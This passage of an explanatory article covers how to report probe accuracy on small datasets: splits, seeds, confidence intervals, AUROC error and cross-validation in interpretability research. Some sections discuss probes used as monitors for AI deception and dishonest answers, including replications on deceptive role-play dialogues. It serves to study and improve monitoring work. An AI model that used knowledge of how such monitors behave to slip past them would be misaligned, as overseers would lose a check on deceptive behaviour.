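# Reporting probe accuracy on small datasets: random splits, seeds and sparse probes

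## What does a probe's accuracy measure?

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they carry enough information to predict a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true or which language it is in. The network's own weights stay fixed during this training. Researchers who study language models usually report the result as a single number, such as "the probe reached 85% accuracy", often from one random split of a few hundred labelled examples. They sometimes also report that a probe restricted to a handful of the network's units does almost as well.

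### Activations, neurons and dimensions

An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that a network computes internally while processing an input. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between token positions. Feed-forward layers work on each token separately. They multiply the residual vector by a matrix, apply a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiply by a second matrix to produce a vector of the same width as the residual stream.

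Here, "neuron" means one unit of a feed-forward layer, after the nonlinearity, and "dimension" means one coordinate of the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) explains that the nonlinearity acts on each neuron individually, which makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself. Nothing comparable singles out the dimensions of the residual stream, so there is no reason to expect a feature of the text to line up with one of them.

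### One experiment, step by step

The experiment starts with labelled texts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares probing methods on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball (yes for Jimmy Butler, no for Steve Balboni). The researcher runs the model on each text and records the activations at one layer and one token position. Kantamneni and colleagues used the last token because the model has processed the whole text by then.

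A probe's accuracy depends on how it combines the tokens of a text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of combining the tokens of a conversation in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. The last-token probe did consistently poorly, and the three probes that averaged over all tokens, with or without weights, did best. They chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means splitting the data into parts, then training on all but one part and testing on that one, for each part in turn.

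This step produces a table with one row per text, one column per activation dimension, and a further column for the labels. The example used from here on has 600 labelled texts and 4,096 dimensions. The arithmetic is the same whether the columns hold residual dimensions or neurons.

The next step is the split, one division of the examples into a training part and a test part. An 80/20 split leaves 480 texts for training and 120 for testing. A random number generator assigns each text to one of the two parts, and the seed is the number that determines its output. Depending on the program, the seed may also determine the probe's starting weights and the order of the data.

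The probe is usually a logistic regression. It turns the activation vector x of a text into a probability that the label is 1:

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each of the 4,096 dimensions and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the average loss on the training texts plus a penalty on large weights. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, a paper about probes of exactly this kind, use the objective

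(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2) Σⱼ wⱼ²

with the labels y written as +1 and −1. The logarithm is large where the probe is confidently wrong. The last term is the L2 penalty, a cost on squared weights, which spreads weight over correlated dimensions; λ sets its strength. An L1 penalty has λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| in that place and sets many weights to exactly zero, which is one way to obtain a sparse probe, a probe that gives weight to only a few inputs. Some penalty is necessary. If a boundary separates the two classes of the training set completely, doubling w and b lowers the loss further, and doubling them again lowers it again, so that without a penalty no finite solution exists.

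Validation data is used to choose λ. Gao and colleagues divide their examples 64/16/20, which in the running example gives 384 texts for training, 96 for validation and 120 for testing. They rescale each dimension using its mean and standard deviation on the training texts only, fit one probe for each candidate λ, and keep the λ with the highest accuracy on the validation texts. They then refit the probe on the training and validation texts together (480 again) and score it on the test texts.

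Researchers use training data to fit a probe's weights, validation data to choose settings such as the layer or the penalty, and test data to measure the accuracy they report. If they also use the test data to choose those settings, the test score is no longer a fair measure. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of a researcher who builds many probes of a new type and keeps the one with the best test score. The new type may then appear to beat its rivals only because the researcher used the test data to choose the probe.

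### Accuracy, balanced accuracy, AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the probe's answer (yes if the probability exceeds 0.5) matches the label. If the probe in the example gets 102 of its 120 test items right, its accuracy is 85%, and each item accounts for 0.83 percentage points.

Accuracy can be misleadingly high when the classes are unequal in size. If 108 of the 120 texts are negative, a classifier that labels every text negative scores 90%. Balanced accuracy, the measure used in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), is the mean of the percentage of positives classified correctly and the percentage of negatives classified correctly. This classifier gets 0% of the positives and 100% of the negatives right, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as chance.

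AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. With 12 positives and 108 negatives there are 1,296 pairs, and AUROC is the fraction in the right order, with a tie counting as half. Because AUROC uses no threshold, a probe can have a perfect AUROC of 1.0 but a balanced accuracy of 50% if it ranks every text correctly and gives them all a probability above 0.5. Chance is 0.5 whatever the class sizes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), random, unfitted directions gave an AUROC of about 0.5 at every layer of six models.

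### More dimensions than examples

The probe may well classify all 480 of its training texts correctly, but this would mean almost nothing. A counting result by Cover (1965) explains why. There are 2^p ways to divide p points in N dimensions into two classes, and Cover counted how many of these a flat boundary can separate, with one class on each side.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the answer by adding one point at a time. Take any division of the first p points that some flat boundary achieves. If such a boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, and the old division gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the divisions that double number C(p, N−1), and

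C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1)

which works out to

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

When p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient of p−1 and adds up to 2^(p−1). The total is then 2^p, so all labellings are separable. With 480 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can therefore fit labels assigned by coin toss as well as it fits the true ones. Half of all labellings would still be separable at p = 2N, or 8,192 training texts in this example.

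The theorem assumes points in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that this assumption usually fails for data concentrated on low-dimensional structures, and show that the number of dimensions the points span then limits the number of separable labellings. If the 480 activation vectors spanned only 200 dimensions, at most about one labelling in eight thousand would be separable. If they span 480 dimensions, every labelling is separable, and 4,096 columns leave plenty of room for that. Gao and colleagues report that labelled activations are often nearly separable in practice. A strong penalty can keep a probe from fitting the training data perfectly, but its training score is still a poor guide.

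Cover also considered the label of a new point. Unless the training examples outnumber the capacity of the boundaries (8,192 in the example), the new point's class is probably ambiguous, because some boundaries that fit the training set put it on one side and some put it on the other. The penalty selects one of these boundaries, and testing whether it is a good one requires texts from outside the training set.

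Probes can score much higher on training data than on test data. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) trained probes on 200 problems and tens of thousands of activation values to predict whether a model would answer correctly. In several of his settings, AUROC was much higher on the training data than on the test data, so he interprets the probe results cautiously. With shuffled labels, AUROC stayed near chance. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers a larger set of probes, which are nonlinear and therefore even more flexible. For 591 of these probes, the right answer was among the top ten guesses on at least 95% of training examples. For 426 of those 591, it was among the top ten on fewer than 10% of test examples.

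Held-out accuracy distinguishes real labels from arbitrary ones. In the three-way task of *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels had an average accuracy of 0.332, almost exactly a third, across 13 models. Probes trained on the real labels scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on the same models.

### Three quantities behind one number

The 85% of the example is first of all a test score: 102 of these particular 120 texts. As a statement about those texts it is exact, and nobody is interested in those texts. Readers take the number as an estimate of something else, and there are two candidates, which Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) separate in *Cross-validation*. (They write of error, which for present purposes is one minus accuracy.)

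A probe's reported accuracy can be read as an estimate of two different quantities. The first is the accuracy of this fitted probe, with its particular 4,096 weights, on an unlimited supply of new texts from the same source. The second is the average accuracy on new texts of probes fitted by the same procedure, taken over all the training sets of 480 texts that might have been drawn. Bates and colleagues say that the first matters to a practitioner who is about to deploy the model, and the second to a researcher who is comparing methods. The second is also the relevant quantity for a claim such as "layer 20 carries information about truth", because that claim is not about one set of weights.

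The test score is an unbiased estimate of both the fitted probe's accuracy and the procedure's average accuracy, but it is less precise for the average. Its error for the fitted probe comes only from which 120 texts happened to land in the test set, and with so few texts that error is several percentage points. Its error for the average also depends on which 480 texts were used for training, since they may have produced an unusually good or bad probe. A single split has only one training set, so it can't show how much the score would change with another. If the researcher then refits on all 600 texts, as is common before deployment, the refitted probe has no test score.

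Error bars can also measure different things, even when they appear side by side. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the intervals for probes measure how much the test error would vary if one trained another 100 seeds and again picked the best. The intervals for the language-model classifiers measure how precisely the finite test set estimates the true error rate.

The average is defined for training sets of a given size, and that size can change it substantially. In *Before the Choice* (2026), one probe score on the same activations rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then to 0.752 as the training set grew from about 218 examples to 421 and then 852. A low score with 480 texts may therefore be due to the size of the dataset as much as to the network. Even with enough data, a failed probe is weak evidence that the property is absent. According to the consensus on probing, as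 *Excess Separability* (2026) describes it, the failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the model.

### Detection and localisation

A held-out score well above chance supports a detection claim, meaning that one can predict the label from the given activations. What the probe has detected depends on the examples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are other people's names, the probe may be responding to anything political, including the phrase "The Democratic Party". If they are random tokens, it may be responding to people in general.

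A localisation claim, that the information lies in particular neurons and not equally in others, is stronger than a detection claim. The 85% accuracy neither supports nor undermines it, because the probe could use all 4,096 columns. Gurnee and colleagues train probes with at most k non-zero weights, down to a single neuron. If the columns are neurons and a ten-neuron probe also reaches 85%, those ten neurons are enough to predict the label that well. This is still only a detection claim, because another ten, chosen from the remaining 4,086, might predict it as well. A further complication in the residual stream is that rotating the axes would spread the information in ten dimensions over thousands without removing any of it.

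## How far can the score from one random split be from the truth?

The probe in the running example classified 102 of its 120 test texts correctly. With the same weights, it would probably have classified a different number correctly on another 120 texts from the same source. The number of test texts and the probe's accuracy are enough to estimate how large that difference is likely to be.

### The error from the test set

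Let p be the probe's true accuracy, its share of correct answers on an unlimited supply of new texts. Give each test text a 1 if the probe gets it right and a 0 if it doesn't. The mean of this number is p. It lies 1 − p above the mean with probability p, and p below the mean with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

For n independent texts the variances add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the standard deviation that an estimate would show over repeated sampling:

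SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Neither the 4,096 dimensions nor the 480 training texts appear in this formula. At 85% accuracy and 120 test texts the standard error is 3.3 points. An estimate of this kind falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time, so the usual 95% interval runs from 78.6% to 91.4%. At 80% accuracy the figures are:

| Test texts | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
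|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 | 68.9% to 91.1% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72.2% to 87.8% |
| 120 | 3.7 | 72.8% to 87.2% |
| 200 | 2.8 | 74.5% to 85.5% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 76.1% to 83.9% |

Halving the error takes four times as many test texts. An interval of plus or minus 2 points at 80% accuracy would need about 1,540 test texts, more than twice the size of the example's whole dataset. The formula also assumes that the texts are independent. Ten paraphrases of one sentence carry less information than ten unrelated sentences, so the true error for a test set with many paraphrases is larger than the formula gives.

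### Scores near 100%

Since p is unknown, the interval above uses the observed accuracy instead. This does little harm at 80% but fails near 100%. For example, a dataset of 240 examples might have 48 for testing. If the probe gets 47 of those right, the interval runs from 93.9% to 102.0%. If it gets all 48 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to just 100%. Yet a probe with a true accuracy of 95% would get all 48 right about one time in twelve.

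The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids this. It contains every value of p for which the observed accuracy p̂ is no more than z standard errors away, and it computes the standard error from that p, not from p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in p, and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

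with z = 1.96 for 95%. When every answer is correct, the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). For 48 out of 48 that is 48/51.84, or about 93%. A direct calculation agrees: a probe with a true accuracy of 92.6% gets 48 texts right in a row 2.5% of the time. For the 102 out of 120 of the example, the Wilson interval runs from 77.5% to 90.3%, about a point lower than the normal one. The choice of interval therefore matters little for a middling score and a great deal for a claim of near-perfect accuracy on a few dozen texts.

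### AUROC and the smaller class

AUROC compares pairs of examples, and the number of pairs gives a false impression of precision. In the earlier test set of 12 positives and 108 negatives, one badly placed positive can spoil 108 of the 1,296 pairs at once. The variance of AUROC is approximately

V₊/n₊ + V₋/n₋

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. V₊ is the variance, across positives, of the share of negatives each one outranks, and V₋ is the corresponding variance across negatives. When there are few positives, the first term usually dominates, and adding negatives does not reduce it.

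Hanley and McNeil published a formula in 1982 that estimates this error from the AUROC and the two class sizes, assuming a particular shape for the score distributions. For an AUROC of 0.90, it gives a standard error of 0.029 with 60 positives and 60 negatives, and 0.060 with 12 positives and 108 negatives. In the second case, raising the negatives to 10,000 leaves the error at 0.060, while adding 12 positives and keeping the 108 negatives lowers it to 0.043.

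Drug discovery provides some extreme cases. *Validating the validation* (Robinson, Glen and Lee, 2020) reanalysed a large comparison of methods for predicting whether a compound is active in a laboratory test. On one test set of 32 active and 3 inactive compounds, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.035 to 0.94. On another, with 5,553 active and 13,855 inactive compounds, the interval was 0.883 to 0.895. A third test set had only two active compounds and one inactive compound, so the AUROC could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

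### The draw of the training set

So far the probe has been fixed. For a claim about a layer or a method, the draw of the training texts adds a second part to the error:

Var(score) = E[p(1 − p)]/n + Var(p)

The first term is the test-set variance, averaged over training sets. The second is the variance of the true accuracy from one training set to another. Adding test texts shrinks only the first term. If true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points around 85%, the standard error in the example would rise from 3.3 to 3.8 points.

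With very small samples, accuracy estimates may not even show which classifiers are better than others. *Scientific knowledge is possible with small-sample classification* describes an experiment with gene measurements from the tumours of 295 breast cancer patients. The experimenters drew 50 patients, selected 10 genes, fitted a linear classifier to predict good or poor prognosis, and estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests on one example at a time and trains on all the others. They used the remaining 245 patients to get a good approximation of the true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates varied widely and had almost no relation to the true errors, so an unusually good estimate gave little reason to think that a classifier was better than average.

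### Dividing a fixed number of examples

With 600 labelled texts, moving some from the test set to the training set usually improves the probe but makes the estimate of its accuracy less precise. At 85% accuracy, the test-set standard error would be 3.3 points for a 480/120 training/test split, 2.5 points for 400/200 and 2.1 points for 300/300. These figures assume the same accuracy for every split, although a probe trained on 300 texts is usually worse than one trained on 480.

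Dobbin and Simon (2011), in *Optimally splitting cases for training and testing high dimensional classifiers*, worked out the best compromise for gene-expression data, where measurements also far outnumber cases. They took the target to be the accuracy of the classifier that a researcher would finally fit on all n cases. The expected squared error of an estimate from t training cases then has three parts:

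- the variance of the true accuracy among training sets of size t
- the binomial variance from the n − t test cases
- the squared bias, which arises because a classifier trained on t cases is on average worse than one trained on all n

In their simulations, the first part was generally small. The bias dominated when the training set was small, and the binomial variance dominated when the test set was very small.

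The best split depended on how fast the classifier learned. For a lymphoma dataset of 240 patients, the best split was 150 for training and 90 for testing. For a dataset of 131 brain tumours, it was 40 for training and 91 for testing, because accuracy stopped improving after about 40 training cases. When the two classes hardly differed, so that no good classifier was possible, the best split put nearly all the cases in the test set. Dobbin and Simon found that using two thirds of the cases for training was close to optimal when there were at least 100 cases and accuracy was 85% or more. On their five real datasets, the typical error was between 0.1 and 2.2 points higher with this rule than with the best split.

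By that rule, the example should use 400 texts for training and 200 for testing. Whether the rule works for probes depends on the learning curve. In *Before the Choice*, the probe score was still rising steeply between 421 and 852 training examples. In such a case, a smaller training set would make the estimate noticeably too low.

Cross-validation reduces the trade-off. Five-fold cross-validation splits the 600 texts into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other 480 texts, which gives 600 test predictions. If those predictions were independent, the standard error at 85% accuracy would be 1.5 points. They are not quite independent, because any two of the probes share most of their training texts.

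### Ten points at a hundred samples

Researchers who decode brain images faced this problem before researchers who probe language models. They train a classifier to predict what a person is looking at, or whether a patient has a disease, from a small number of images with thousands of measurements each. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, collected sample sizes from 642 such studies and found a median of 89. He used real data, simulations and a simple binomial calculation to examine how far a cross-validated accuracy typically lies from the true one.

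Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) measured this error on real data in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*. They split each dataset in half, ran cross-validation on one half, and compared the result with the same models' accuracy on the other. About one estimate in twenty was at least 10 points too high, and about one in twenty was at least 10 points too low. The experiment uses the data that practitioners use, but accuracy on the other half is itself an estimate of the true accuracy.

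The simulations don't have that weakness. Varoquaux drew two classes of points from Gaussian distributions in 100 dimensions, spaced so that a linear classifier reached 75% accuracy, and measured each classifier's true accuracy on 10,000 new points. He repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the range that contained the middle 90% of the errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, and the range that the standard error across folds would give. The last column gives the binomial range for the same number of independent test items.

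| Samples | Leave-one-out: actual | Leave-one-out: from folds | 50 random splits: actual | 50 random splits: from folds | Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18.9 | ±13.8 | ±15.3 | ±3.4 | ±13.0 |
| 100 | ±10.3 | ±7.4 | ±8.1 | ±2.0 | ±7.1 |
| 300 | ±5.9 | ±4.1 | ±4.1 | ±1.1 | ±4.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.9 | ±2.2 | ±2.1 | ±0.6 | ±2.3 |

The sample sizes here count all the examples used in cross-validation, not just the test part of one split. With 300 samples or more, using fifty random splits narrowed the error range to about the binomial range but no further, because the remaining error comes from the examples themselves.

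The error bars in the columns computed from folds are too narrow. Each of the fifty splits of 100 samples tests on 20 of them, so there are 1,000 predictions but only 100 different samples. The usual formula divides the spread across splits by the square root of 50, as if each split had brought new data. The resulting range was about a quarter of the true one, and for leave-one-out it was about 73%. Corrected standard errors can account for the overlap. Robinson and colleagues repeated the simulation for AUROC with 300 samples and three folds, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 79.7% of the time.

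Varoquaux also replaced the fitted classifier with the best possible rule, which he knew because he had generated the data. That rule doesn't depend on a training set, so any error in its measured accuracy comes from the draw of the test items. These errors were very similar to those for the fitted classifier. In this simulation at least, the draw of the test items contributed much more to the error than the draw of the training set.

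He gives rough bounds of ±15 points for 30 samples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000, and warns that they are wider when observations are correlated or the classifier is unstable. These are 90% ranges, so one estimate in ten should fall outside them. If the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the bound for cross-validation on the example's 600 texts would be about ±4 points.

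With errors this large, the best of many methods can score well by chance. Varoquaux took brain images of people looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, so that no method should beat 50%. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the scores lay between 44% and 52%. The best score rose to 57% with 6 sessions and 71% with 4. In the published studies that Varoquaux reviewed, reported accuracy tended to fall as sample size rose. He thinks researchers choosing the best of many analyses could explain the trend, though larger studies may also have more varied patients.

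### Scores that change with the seed

A replication of deception probes in August 2026 shows the same effect in a language model. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had released 84 honest and 203 deceptive dialogues in which a large model plays a role. The replication used the activations of smaller models on these dialogues. With a single split into training and validation sets, AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the seed. The author attributed much of this variation to the validation set, which held only about 17 honest dialogues, and switched to five-fold cross-validation. The cross-validated AUROC was 0.9365 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

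The class counts fit this explanation. The test set, a fifth of the dataset, has about 17 honest and 41 deceptive dialogues. With that few, an AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, depending on the assumed shape of the scores. The gap of 0.09 between the lowest and highest seed is two or three standard errors, which is what test-set noise alone would produce across a handful of seeds. Differences in the training dialogues may also have contributed, but the range can't show how much of the gap came from each source.

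Before running the main tests, the author set a minimum of 0.94 for this result, and the score of 0.9365 fell short by 0.0035. Even if all 287 dialogues count as independent test items, the standard error is about 0.015. The shortfall is a quarter of that, so neither this score nor one just above 0.94 could show whether the probe was good enough.

Two medical studies from 2026 repeated their splits and found even wider ranges. *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance* tested models that predict death from liver cancer within a year. Over six 80/20 splits, the AUROC of a random forest ranged from 0.731 to 0.892. The original split, with seed 42, scored near the top of the range for all three types of model tested. In *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural hemorrhage*, a study of bleeding around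 the brain, AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804 over 20 splits, with a mean of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.041. The original score of 0.688 was close to the mean. Readers could not have told from the original scores alone that the first study's was unusually high and the second's was typical.

The liver cancer researchers repeated the whole procedure for each seed, including the choice of settings, while the others kept the settings fixed. Only the liver cancer range therefore includes variation from choosing the settings. Such differences are common when a seed controls more than the split.

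### Few training examples, many test examples

A probe trained on little data can still be good. Training on fewer of the available texts may make the probe less accurate, but it leaves more texts for testing, so its accuracy can be measured more precisely. A probe trained on 100 of the 600 texts and tested on the other 500 would have a test-set standard error of 1.6 points at 85% accuracy, half that of the original split. If it still scored 85%, the evidence for the probe would be stronger than with the original split.

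Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how few examples a probe needs. They had in mind a monitor for rare misbehaviour, where developers might have thousands of normal examples and only a few bad ones. They trained probes to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9b, with 1,750 negative training examples, and dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 340. They compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of positives and negatives, and repeated each run with 10 seeds that reshuffled the splits.

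With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty, for the five probes that did best in that range. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the probes on spam text messages instead of emails, the benefit of extra negatives mostly disappeared. AUROC rose by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and fell by 0.011 with 50 to 150. They also had a language model write more spam emails in the style of the real ones. Doubling the positives with these synthetic emails raised AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real ones, but probes trained with ten or twenty times as many synthetic emails did worse than those trained with moderate numbers.

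These experiments first appeared at a workshop in 2025 under the title *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. They support the view that a few positives can be enough, at least for simple concepts. The word "reliable" in the title calls for more caution, because the reported gains are averages over seeds, while a developer with three real cases of misbehaviour has only one sample of three. Tyagi and Heimersheim created the scarcity artificially, so they had plenty of positives left for a balanced test set, though they don't state its size. A developer who has only ten positives and trains on all of them has none left to test on.

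Sometimes the test data can come from a separate source, so the test set doesn't have to shrink when the training set grows. The score then also depends on how different the two sources are. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on separate datasets. They also varied the number of training examples and found that the probes learned from few examples about as efficiently as a fine-tuned language model with one billion parameters, and more efficiently than one with eight billion.

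### How many examples does a comparison need?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate in advance how many examples a comparison needs, such as whether a probe does better on one model's activations than on another's. The researcher runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and notes the difference between their scores. A theorem from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each probe should be within half that difference of the best probe of its kind. If both are that close, they should rank in the right order.

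The theorem they use states that, except with probability δ, the gap between the fitted probe and the best one is at most

√(2 log(2|F|/δ)/n)

for accuracy, where n is the number of training examples and |F| is the number of different probes that the fitting procedure could produce. Zhu and colleagues set δ to one in a hundred million. For 4,096 dimensions they calculate that a gap of 0.05 requires about 40,000 training examples. For the 480 of the running example, the same calculation gives a gap of 0.45, which is no guarantee worth having.

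Even these figures are too favourable, because the count of probes contains a mistake. Zhu and colleagues assume that each of the 4,097 parameters can take 2³² values, and they calculate |F| by multiplying the two numbers, but the correct count is 2³² raised to the power 4,097. With that count, the bound at 65,536 training examples is 1.67 rather than the 0.039 they report. Two accuracies can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 1.67 gives no information.

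Their experiments are more useful than the formula. They estimated statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, by repeatedly sampling subsets of the test data. The usual target is 0.8. A test set of 256 examples was enough to distinguish the language model BERT from a deliberately damaged copy, with accuracies about 13 points apart. On a task about verb tense, 1,024 test examples were too few to distinguish BERT from GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, but 4,096 were enough. For this comparison, the formula gave between 158,000 and 4.6 million training examples, depending on the pilot, but 16,384 were enough. The third comparison was between a logistic regression and a small neural network on the same activations, and it showed no reliable difference even with 16,384 test examples.

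McNemar's test, which these power estimates are based on, also works for comparing two probes on the same small test set. It uses only the texts that exactly one probe gets right. If only the first probe is right on b texts and only the second on c, the difference is significant at the 5% level when (b − c)²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84. Suppose two probes disagree on 20 of the 120 test texts in the example. For the difference to be significant, one probe must be right on at least 15 of those 20, which is a lead of at least 8.3 points in accuracy.

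## What does a change of seed vary, and what does it leave fixed?

A program that trains a probe may draw random numbers at several points, and one seed often controls all of them. A new seed can change:

- the split of the 600 texts
- the starting weights, from which the fitting procedure begins
- the order of the data, since many procedures update the weights after each small batch of texts, and some solvers for logistic regression also visit the texts in random order
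- dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a multilayer probe during training
- any text that the language model itself generates, if the researcher samples its answers instead of always taking the most likely token

In the last case the activations change too, and sometimes the labels. Vera's probes, for example, predicted whether a model would answer a problem correctly. If the model answers again with a new sampling seed, it may get some problems wrong that it got right before.

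"Standard deviation over ten seeds" therefore has no definite meaning until a paper states what the seeds changed. If they changed only the starting weights, all ten probes train on the same 480 texts and are tested on the same 120. If those 120 happen to be easy, all ten scores are too high by about the same amount. The scores still have a standard error of 3.3 points from the draw of the test texts, but the spread across seeds doesn't include it.

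### When the starting weights matter

For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, the starting weights should hardly matter. Let qᵢ be the probability that the probe gives to label 1 for training text i. If the weights move in a straight line in some direction v, the second derivative of the objective along that line is

(1/n) Σᵢ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(v·xᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ vⱼ²

The first term is never negative and the second is always positive, so the objective curves upwards in every direction. It can't have two minima, because it would have to curve downwards somewhere between them. Every starting point therefore leads to the same weights if the solver runs until it converges. A solver that starts from zero and uses all the texts at every step has no randomness, so ten seeds would give identical probes. The standard deviation would be zero only because the seed had nothing to control.

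Without the penalty, this guarantee no longer holds. The gradient of the unpenalised loss is a weighted sum of the training activations, and 480 activation vectors span at most 480 of the 4,096 dimensions. Plain gradient descent never changes the weights in the remaining 3,616 or more directions, so they keep their random starting values. These weights have no effect on the training texts, but new texts vary in those directions, so the weights add noise to their scores. An L2 penalty shrinks these weights to zero. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, changes weights outside the span, but the result still depends on the starting values.

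The training loss can have many minima, even with a penalty, for probes with several layers and for attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Two seeds may then produce probes that fit the training texts equally well but disagree on new ones.

### Three seeds and 48 sentences

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether language models represent who is to act in sentences such as "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". Mary is the one to leave in the first sentence, and John is in the second. The dataset has 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German. The probe receives activations from one layer and chooses between the two names.

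Lu and colleagues scored their probes by leave-one-out cross-validation, which leaves no random split for a seed to change. They repeated the training with the seeds 1729, 2718 and 3141, and all three runs cover the same 48 sentences. They don't list what the seed sets, but the starting weights are the obvious candidate. The accuracies they report are all multiples of 1/48, so they convert into numbers of correct answers:

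| Model | Seed 1729 | Seed 2718 | Seed 3141 | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 45 | 45 | 43 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 40 | 39 | 43 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 48 | 47 | 47 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 39 | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Base | 29 | 23 | 30 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-4 E4B Instruct | 31 | 29 | 35 | 5.2 |

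The probe for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct got 30 of 48 sentences right with all three seeds, so its accuracy was 62.5% with a standard deviation of zero. But the binomial standard error of 62.5% on 48 sentences is 7.0 points. The 95% interval, about 49% to 76%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The three probes may also have made different predictions, since each could have been right about a different 30 sentences.

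Lu and colleagues estimated the sampling error separately, with a bootstrap. They resampled the original dataset with replacement 10,000 times, keeping each sentence with its translations because translations, like paraphrases, are not independent. The 95% intervals were between 23 and 42 points wide. Reading the last column of the table as the uncertainty of the scores would therefore make them seem several times more precise than they are.

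Lu and colleagues meant the seed table only to rule out unlucky probe training as the reason probes did better than the models' own answers, and for most of the models it does. The probe for Qwen3-0.6B Instruct got 83% right in the main run, against 51% for the model's answers, and a seed effect of 3.5 points can't explain that gap. For Gemma-4 E4B Base, the comparison depends on the seed. The model's own answers were right 56% of the time, and the probe in the table scored 4 and 6 points higher than that with two of the seeds and 8 points lower with the third.

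Three seeds also give a very rough estimate of the spread. Lu and colleagues divided the sum of squared deviations by three, which gives the spread of those three runs only. Dividing by two instead estimates the spread over seeds in general, and raises the standard deviation from 6.4 points to 7.9. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

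These logistic regressions probably depend so much on the seed because they had no penalty and many more inputs than training sentences. Lu and colleagues also trained them with Adam for a fixed 100 passes through the data, whether or not they had converged. Adding a penalty and using a solver that runs to convergence would probably have removed most of the variation in the table, but the sampling error of 7 points would have remained.

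### Changing the split and the starting weights together

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses seeds that vary more of the experiment. It follows OLMo-2, a one-billion-parameter language model, through 37 checkpoints from early in its training. One dataset has 200 pairs of sentences in which changing a mild word changes the moral meaning, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a hungry stranger or to a wealthy one. The probes were trained on 160 pairs and tested on the other 40.

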